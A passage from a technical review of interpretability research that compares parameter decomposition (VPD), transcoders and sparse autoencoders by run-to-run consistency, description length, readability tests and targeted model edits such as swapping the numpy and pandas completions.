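Separate runs of VPD agree with each other much more than chance would predict, but much less than runs of transcoders trained in the usual way. The training objective probably explains part of the gap, because transcoders trained on the final output, as VPD is, were no more consistent than VPD. VPD is the weight-based method least prone to splitting, but it does not yet find the same parts in every run, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to find a network's one true set of parts.

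Some of the disagreement may be harmless. The identity matrix inserted into the pentagon model has endlessly many equally good splits, since any angle t will do:

I = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, where a = (cos t, sin t) and b = (−sin t, cos t)

Two runs might choose pairs that are 45 degrees apart. The similarity would be 0.71 between their directions and only 0.5 between their rank-one matrices, even though both pairs add up to exactly the same map.

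Grouping the subcomponents raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. If this explanation were complete, grouping should have restored most of the agreement. However, the grouping was loosely tuned and may have produced the wrong groups. A fairer test would check whether the subcomponents from different runs span the same spaces, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for SAEs.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

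Researchers can count the explanations directly in a very small network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network uses and where they are.

They first looked for circuits by trying every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent labellings, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

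One neuron can have two labels, depending on the threshold above which it counts as "on". A neuron that adds two binary inputs has the value 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It computes OR if the threshold is 0.5 and AND if the threshold is 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two different formulas for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing those neurons always had the effect on the output that the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

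Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits went from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of circuits, at least up to four gates. It's hard to say what this implies for language models, which are far larger but also perform far more tasks.

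This is strong evidence against treating a circuit as the explanation just because it reproduces the output. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. The result is less relevant to VPD, because the circuits only had to work with everything else removed. Requiring them to work no matter how much of the rest was removed would probably exclude many of them, but the study didn't test that.

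### One true division, several, or none

The view that each network has one true factorisation fits toy models well. Stochastic parameter decomposition found the same five pieces of the pentagon from different random starts. In language models, the best evidence for this view is that about half the latents in the GPT-2 study appeared in nearly every run. But those latents might reflect regular patterns in the activations rather than separate steps in the computation. VPD targets the computation more directly, and its results vary more.

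Others accept that several factorisations may be valid. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a whole space of equally good, faithful factorisations. They note that neural networks are easy to train partly because so many good solutions exist. This analogy is only suggestive, since many networks could do the same task even if each could be divided in only one way. The identity map is better support because the choice of its pieces is arbitrary.

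Some of these alternatives are compatible. Two pairs of axes for the same plane are different coordinates, and a coarse division can be as accurate as a fine one. Two formulas for XOR are harder to reconcile, because they differ on which intermediate results the network computes. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone could use either formula to predict or control a network, but would still not know which steps the network takes.

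It is also possible that real networks have no discrete parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling their components "mechanisms" assumes that mechanisms exist outside toy models, and that a subcomponent's importance is a matter of degree. The curved shapes that Bhalla and colleagues found in activations fit this view, as does Kervadec and colleagues' evidence of dense computation. The GPT-2 study counts against the strongest version of it, in which training produces only a smooth continuum. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all the runs or almost none, and the stable ones largely vanished when the weights were random. If there were only a continuum, it would be hard to explain why so many runs divided it in the same places. A network could also have discrete parts in some regions and only shared spaces in others, which roughly matches the pattern of stable and unstable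 latents.

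## Is the shortest description the right one?

When several factorisations pass the same tests and different runs find different ones, researchers need another reason to prefer one. The main proposal is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to state. Braun and colleagues derived the aims of attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) from this principle.

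Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, make the principle precise by imagining that one person sends a layer's activations to another. The sender transmits a dictionary of latents once. For each input, the sender then transmits only which latents are active and how strongly:

total length = bits for the dictionary + bits for the active latents on every input

Among the dictionaries whose error stays below a chosen tolerance, MDL picks the one with the shortest total description. This choice can be trusted because a short description can fit a lot of data only if the data have some regularity. For example, fewer than one in 500 random bit strings can be shortened by ten bits or more.

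### Counting the bits

Naming one part out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, because 2¹² is 4,096. Naming one out of 65,536 takes 16 bits. If an input activates 20 parts in the smaller dictionary and 14 in the larger one, naming them takes 240 bits with the smaller dictionary and only 224 with the larger. But the larger dictionary is sixteen times as long.

Whether a larger dictionary shortens the total description depends on how much data there is to describe. Suppose each part is a list of 768 numbers, stored at 8 bits each. The 61,440 extra parts then take about 377 million bits. At a saving of 16 bits per input, they make the total description shorter after about 24 million inputs. Language models train on billions of tokens, so in practice the dictionary adds almost nothing to the total length.

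The remaining penalty on dictionary size is rather weak. Doubling a dictionary of 4,096 parts adds one bit to each part's name, so it shortens the description once the number of active parts falls from 20 to 18.

### Shortening the activations

For a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with D latents, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an upper limit on the cost per input:

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here L0 is the number of active latents, and B is the number of bits used to encode each one's strength. An open SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents with 65 active, which comes to about 1,405 bits per token when B is 7. Sending all 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, but keeps some information that the SAE loses.

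The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent is active for each text, but identifying it takes about 2,000 bits. The paper gives the total as 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies the identifier's length by 7, but its formula adds 7, which gives about 2,006. With that total, the SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

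They also trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The shortest description used latents that looked like pen strokes. Narrower SAEs learned small fragments, and wider ones learned nearly whole digits. This is encouraging, because nothing in the method specified strokes. But the researchers judged the latents by eye, and pictures of digits are a much easier case than a language model's activations.

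Description length also gives a rule for when feature splitting is worthwhile. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second always has a lower L0, but it doesn't always give a shorter description.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
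|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Under MDL, the two latents are therefore better when the features are independent, and three are better when the features usually occur together. These figures are for a sender that encodes each latent separately. An ideal code for all the latents together would be the same length for both dictionaries, because both carry the same information.

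Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate encoding by arguing that people need to understand each latent without keeping track of the others. The preference for two latents therefore comes from a readability requirement that they add to MDL.

### Shortening the weights in use

Braun and colleagues apply the principle to the weights that a network needs on each input. Their ideal description length has the same two terms, for names and rank, that Bushnaq and colleagues later used to group the subcomponents of adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Here α, the number of bits that each unit of rank adds, is the precision of a rank-one piece's attribution.

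In practice, someone has to choose α, which controls how finely the method divides the network. When α is very large, every component has rank one. When α is zero, the best solution is to leave the network whole, because naming the only component takes no bits. We can't use MDL to choose the right resolution until we have decided how much a component's internal complexity should count toward the description length.

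Bushnaq and colleagues explain the two terms by imagining two readers. One already has the dictionary and needs only the names of the active components. The other wants an explanation of a single input and also needs the matrices. The description length doesn't count sending the dictionary once, which they treat as negligible for a large dataset.

### Where rank fails as a measure

Rank is only a proxy for how much a part does. In the ping pong construction, merging the 64 circuits into eight rank-one pieces leaves the rank in use unchanged and reduces the bits needed to name a piece from 6 to 3. If description length is based on names and true rank, the merged pieces therefore give a shorter description, even though each piece combines unrelated circuits.

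VPD's frequency penalty is meant to prevent such mergers. If s is the sum of a subcomponent's importances over a batch, each raised to the power p, the penalty adds up

s log₂(1 + s)

over all subcomponents and divides the total by the number of tokens. For importances of 0 or 1, s is simply the number of tokens on which the subcomponent matters.

Suppose eight circuits each matter on 100 tokens, with no overlap. If they are merged into one piece, the frequency penalty is 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,700. If they are kept as eight pieces, it is 8 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 5,300. The ordinary importance penalty is 800 in both cases, so the frequency penalty determines which division scores better. If all eight circuits mattered on the same 100 tokens, splitting them would raise both penalties.

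The reason for the logarithm is rounding error. A computer stores each subcomponent with a limited number of bits, and every extra bit halves the error. The harm adds up over all the tokens on which the subcomponent matters, so a frequently used subcomponent has to be more precise. If the harm grows with the square of the error, using a subcomponent four times as often requires one more bit. The precision required for a subcomponent used on s tokens therefore grows with log₂ s, and counting those bits once for each token gives s log₂ s.

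That last step makes sense only if the reader receives the matrices again with every input. For a reader who already had the dictionary, the extra precision would add to the description length only once. The derivation also assumes that rounding does equal harm in every subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues say they found the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

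### VPD and transcoders under three counts

A common way to compare methods is to plot accuracy against the number of active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for VPD and for per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, replacing all four MLP layers of their 67-million-parameter model and measuring the rise in loss. But an active part isn't the same size in each method. A per-layer latent has a read and a write direction, which makes 1,536 numbers. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP has 3,840, and so does a cross-layer latent that starts in the first layer and writes to all four. They therefore counted in three ways:

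- active parts per module, where a module is one transcoder layer or one weight matrix;
- active parts per reconstructed MLP output, which allows for VPD's use of two matrices in each MLP and for latents that write to several layers;
- the total number of parameters in the active parts.

With each method trained in its usual way, VPD lost less accuracy at a given level of sparsity under all three counts, so the result doesn't depend on a convenient definition of a part.

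VPD's lead depends on the training objective. The test measured the model's final output, which VPD trains on and ordinary transcoders don't. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the lead disappeared. A per-layer transcoder with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD, but it did this well only on the kind of input it was trained on.

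The transcoders were also trained on less data, 500 million tokens compared with about 13 billion for the main VPD run. The comparison is good evidence that VPD's descriptions are competitive in length, but not that dividing the weights gives shorter descriptions than imitating the layers.

### Shortening a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead shorten a proof that a model is accurate. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, with attention but no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

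The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. Understanding the mechanism makes shorter proofs possible. For example, because the output is a sum of a few separate paths, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers and draw conclusions about the rest from those. An even shorter proof approximates the attention scores with a rank-one matrix that tracks the size of each number.

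The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. These are some of the results, averaged over the models.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
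| Shorter, using more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Shorter, with a cheaper check on attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The numbers of operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two. "Unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters one would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct.

Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that length and understanding are connected. Among models with proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee was usually stronger when the rank-one description of attention was more accurate. A poor explanation can only weaken the guarantee here, not make it false, so this is better evidence for the connection than a short description of activations would be.

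But the shortest proofs guaranteed much lower performance than the models achieved. Gross and colleagues blame small errors with no apparent structure. If a proof simplifies several matrices and nobody knows how the resulting errors combine, it has to allow for the worst combination. For one set of matrices, this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. VPD's search for the worst masks has a similar difficulty.

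The method has so far worked only on very simple models, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into them. A proof about accuracy also doesn't cover which wrong answers a model gives, so such proofs wouldn't settle every dispute about mechanism even if the method scaled to larger models.

### The length depends on the code

Ordinary decisions about the code can change which dictionary gives the shorter description. The order in which the sender lists the active parts carries no information, so a better code would ignore it. Twenty parts can be listed in 20! orders, so ignoring the order saves about 61 bits, while for fourteen parts it saves only about 36. This difference reverses the result in the earlier example, but the result reverses again if the sender also transmits each active part's strength at 7 bits.

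| Code | 20 active of 4,096 | 14 active of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Names in order | 240 bits | 224 bits |
| Names, ignoring order | 179 bits | 188 bits |
| Names, ignoring order, plus strengths | 319 bits | 286 bits |

Choosing parts by code length can also favor nested ones, such as "animal" and "bird". Every bird is an animal, so a sender could transmit "bird" only when "animal" is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this code is shorter than one with separate latents for birds and for other animals, even though it has a higher L0.

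*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The measures can rank the same explanations differently. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most the size of a translator between the two languages, but that limit is little help when rival explanations differ by only a few bits per input.

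### Short descriptions can be wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE that was allowed 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. When they allowed only five, the SAE learned latents that mixed features which tend to occur together. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 correct features under the same limit.

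Someone choosing from a plot of accuracy against sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. MDL can lead to the same mistake if the tolerance is loose. With a tolerance of 3, the mixed dictionary meets it with five active latents, while the correct one needs more. Both have 50 latents, so the wrong description is shorter. A stricter tolerance would help, but in a real model nobody knows the right number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. They suggest looking for the setting at which the latents' write directions overlap least, which identified the true number in their artificial data.

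The shortest description may also be false for a more basic reason, which is that the network itself may use a longer method than it needs to. If it has memorised a table of sums, "it adds the two numbers" is a short and accurate description of its outputs but a false account of how it produces them. Methods that divide the weights are partly protected from this error, because their parts must add up to the network's actual weights.

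MDL also doesn't always pick a single answer. If every input needs both pieces of a two-dimensional identity matrix, all the ways of splitting the matrix have the same description length under the measure that Braun and colleagues use. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that MDL makes an SAE's explanation unique can't be true in general.

### Describing the weights and describing the computation

A perfect list of the weights in use may still not explain how the parts interact. Suppose two parts send values a and b, each either 0 or 1, to a neuron. If the neuron computes ReLU(a + b), each part adds its own contribution. If it computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), it fires only when both parts are active, so each part's effect depends on the other. The parts have the same size and take the same number of bits to name in both cases, but the second computation needs a longer explanation.

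The sender's code also leaves out the rule for choosing the active parts, because the receiver is simply told which parts are active. In VPD, that rule is a large, unexplained network.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the length of the weights in use is only a proxy for the length of the computation. They see no reason to think rank and frequency are the best proxies, and they expect that other failures like the merged circuits may have gone unnoticed. There is no principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and they list finding one as an open problem.

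## Can people read the parts and use them?

Description length is only an indirect measure of whether people can understand a set of parts. Researchers can test this directly by checking whether the inputs that activate each part have something in common and whether someone who knows the parts can predict and change what the model does.

### Finding the intruder

In the intruder test, a language model picks the odd one out of five passages, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The test doesn't need a written description of the part, so a badly worded description can't lower the score.

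Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test on the subcomponents of their 67-million-parameter model, which are rank-one pieces of its weight matrices, and on transcoders for the same model. The subcomponents scored drastically better when the researchers stopped counting them as active at causal importances below 0.1. With that cut-off, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) was competitive with transcoders trained to match each layer, and better than transcoders trained, like VPD, on the final output. The cut-off seems fair, since switching off the subcomponents below it hardly changes the model's loss.

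*Weights Read and Write Features* tried cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.1 in larger models, but VPD's scores on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B stayed close to chance. A transcoder adapted to single matrices scored 0.54 on GPT-2 Small, 0.29 on Gemma and 0.60 on Qwen. But the study used one matrix per model, and a different kind each time, so it can't separate the effect of model size from that of the matrix.

Averaging readability scores over all parts can also make a method look better than it is. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, imagine a dictionary in which most latents each detect one pair of adjacent tokens, while a few unreadable latents reconstruct the whole activation vector. If 990 of 1,000 latents were readable, the average score would be very high, even though the other ten did nearly all the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.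 The same advice applies to VPD, because some of its subcomponents matter on almost every token.

### Readable latents in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether readability depends on what a network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the originals. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage activated the latent.

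In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models, where the random networks did relatively badly. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

The control suggests that the readability comes from individual words in the input. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and such a latent is easy to describe. In the random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract features. The usual scores largely fail to measure this difference.

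So a high score can't show that a part reflects something the network learned. A low score is more informative, because parts whose inputs seem unrelated are hard for people to use. An intruder score for subcomponents would be easier to interpret alongside the score for the same model with random weights.

Researchers can also check whether what a part writes fits the inputs that activate it. *Weights Read and Write Features* found the SAE latent that each component affected most, then asked a language model to rate how similar the component and latent were in meaning, from 1 to 3. On Qwen-3-8B, VPD scored 0.17 points higher than random pairings, and the study's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), scored 0.61 points higher than random pairings.

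In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made the SAE partly random. One version froze the read directions at random values, and another froze the write directions. A third let the write directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

| Test | Trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
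|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A latent that keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still have up to 36% of its squared length in other directions, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to where it started. These results are better evidence that the tests are weak than that trained SAEs learn nothing.

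Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them.

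### Making every emoticon look surprised

Changing a model in a planned way is a harder test than readability. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting "o" after an opening such as a colon. Most colons aren't part of emoticons, so an edit that responded to every colon would damage ordinary text.

They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that were active mainly on the first characters of emoticons, and chose one of them. They kept this subcomponent's read direction and replaced its write direction, u, with

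u′ = −αô

where ô is the output direction for the token "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons.

The researchers measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on all text where the subcomponent wasn't important. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the original weights. They trained the adapters to predict "o" and penalised changes to the predictions on the surrounding tokens.

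Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. Those trained on 10 examples did better near emoticons, where training had penalised side effects, but worse on the rest of the text.

The edit worked as intended, but the researchers call the example "cherry picked" because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They measured success only where the chosen subcomponent was active, so the test doesn't show how many emoticons the edit missed. However, they used the subcomponent to find the adapters' training examples, so the adapters benefited from the decomposition too.

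### Swapping two memorised answers

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* tests a more specific prediction. Its method divides only the weights that a model needs for chosen prompts and leaves the rest of each matrix as one piece. The prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd".

In a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, the method found 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to the two prompts erased both completions and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. The researchers then swapped the write directions of two subcomponents, one for each prompt, after adjusting for the strength of their readings. The model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", even in ordinary code. It predicted "np" and "pd" as before in unrelated contexts.

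This is better evidence of faithfulness than removal alone, because the method trains subcomponents to be removable but doesn't train them to be swappable. The researchers also tried only two pairs, and both worked. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, and the researchers expect editing broader knowledge to take more work.

As a control, the researchers decomposed the model using only the two prompts, much as in the earlier GPT-2 test with two sentences about athletes. The subcomponents reproduced the right answers, but removing any of them had heavy side effects elsewhere, which shows why the other text matters.

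### Fine-tuning one number

Another way to edit a model is to keep every direction and change only how strongly chosen subcomponents act. In an exploratory 2026 experiment, a researcher tried this on the 67-million-parameter model, aiming to destroy its ability to predict German but not English.

The first attempt trained one multiplier for each of 16 subcomponents related to German. The training objective mistakenly protected only English, rather than everything except German. Both the 16 multipliers and ordinary low-rank adapters often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian too.

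A language model had labeled each subcomponent. Most of the 16 labels described foreign languages in general, and just one mentioned German alone. Training only that subcomponent's multiplier reduced German predictions to chance after about four tokens of German text and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. Adapters spread over the whole model needed 32 tokens to do the same. Training the single multiplier also barely affected French and Spanish, although the training objective still included nothing to preserve them.

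Here, reading the labels helped the researcher correct a mistake. Location alone doesn't explain the success, because an adapter restricted to the same weight matrix still damaged the other languages. However, the edit also damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent wasn't purely German. The saving in data is also smaller than it looks, because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text. The experiment didn't include a comparison with SAEs, so it can't show that dividing the weights was necessary.

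In larger models, VPD has done worse than competing methods. *Weights Read and Write Features* removed the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen SAE latent, and measured how much that latent changed compared with other latents. The next table shows this precision as a multiple of the precision from removing random components.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
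|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Using SAE latents as targets may favour methods whose parts resemble them. The successful edits in the small model may not carry over.

### SAEs and simple baselines

Researchers have had longer to find uses for SAEs. Smith and colleagues (2025) used them to detect harmful intent in prompts to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They compared this detector with a baseline linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each coordinate of the activations. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

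Even on new datasets with new jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), the linear probe scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did slightly worse on the SAEs' reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

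*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of datasets. SAEs performed best on some of them, but adding SAEs to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve the results.

The evidence on steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations) is mixed. An earlier update from Google DeepMind reported that a single SAE latent for anger in GPT-2 XL worked better than an existing anger vector, but the results for a wedding vector were less clear. Smith and colleagues cite later negative results on steering and on making models forget information. They made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though they still consider SAEs useful in some situations.

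### Discovery instead of control

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and similar differences before training the probes, so the SAEs contributed to the probes' excellent scores. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple baselines could expose such flaws about as well.

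The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the DeepMind results are weak evidence about whether SAEs divide activations correctly. Even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe, Marks argued, because the experiment tests whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Someone on the DeepMind side replied that the large gap still counts against SAEs, and that most of their best applications are in discovery and generating hypotheses.

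Marks also sees a use in removing an unwanted concept when no labelled data isolate it. In one such task, a classifier had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. Researchers could read the latents, pick out those related to gender and switch them off, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still expects the approach to matter where no such shortcut exists.

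### What usefulness can show about the parts

A correct factorisation could fail a practical test. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a model's own concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one in a labelled dataset. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then score worse on that dataset than a probe trained on its labels. A fairer test would be to predict what the model itself will do, such as whether it will refuse.

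Successfully controlling a network's behaviour doesn't prove that a factorisation is correct either. The adapters trained on 947 emoticons beat the manual edit, but an adapter is added to the network, so its success isn't evidence of how the original network is divided. Many different weight changes can have the same effect on behaviour, and training only has to find one of them.

An edit is much better evidence when the parts predict something the method wasn't trained to get right, and when the side effects are as narrow as the parts imply. By that standard, the numpy swap is the strongest result here, but it supports only the swapped subcomponents. Any other factorisation containing them would have predicted the same result, however it divided the rest of the model. To choose between two factorisations, researchers would need an edit for which the two predict different side effects.
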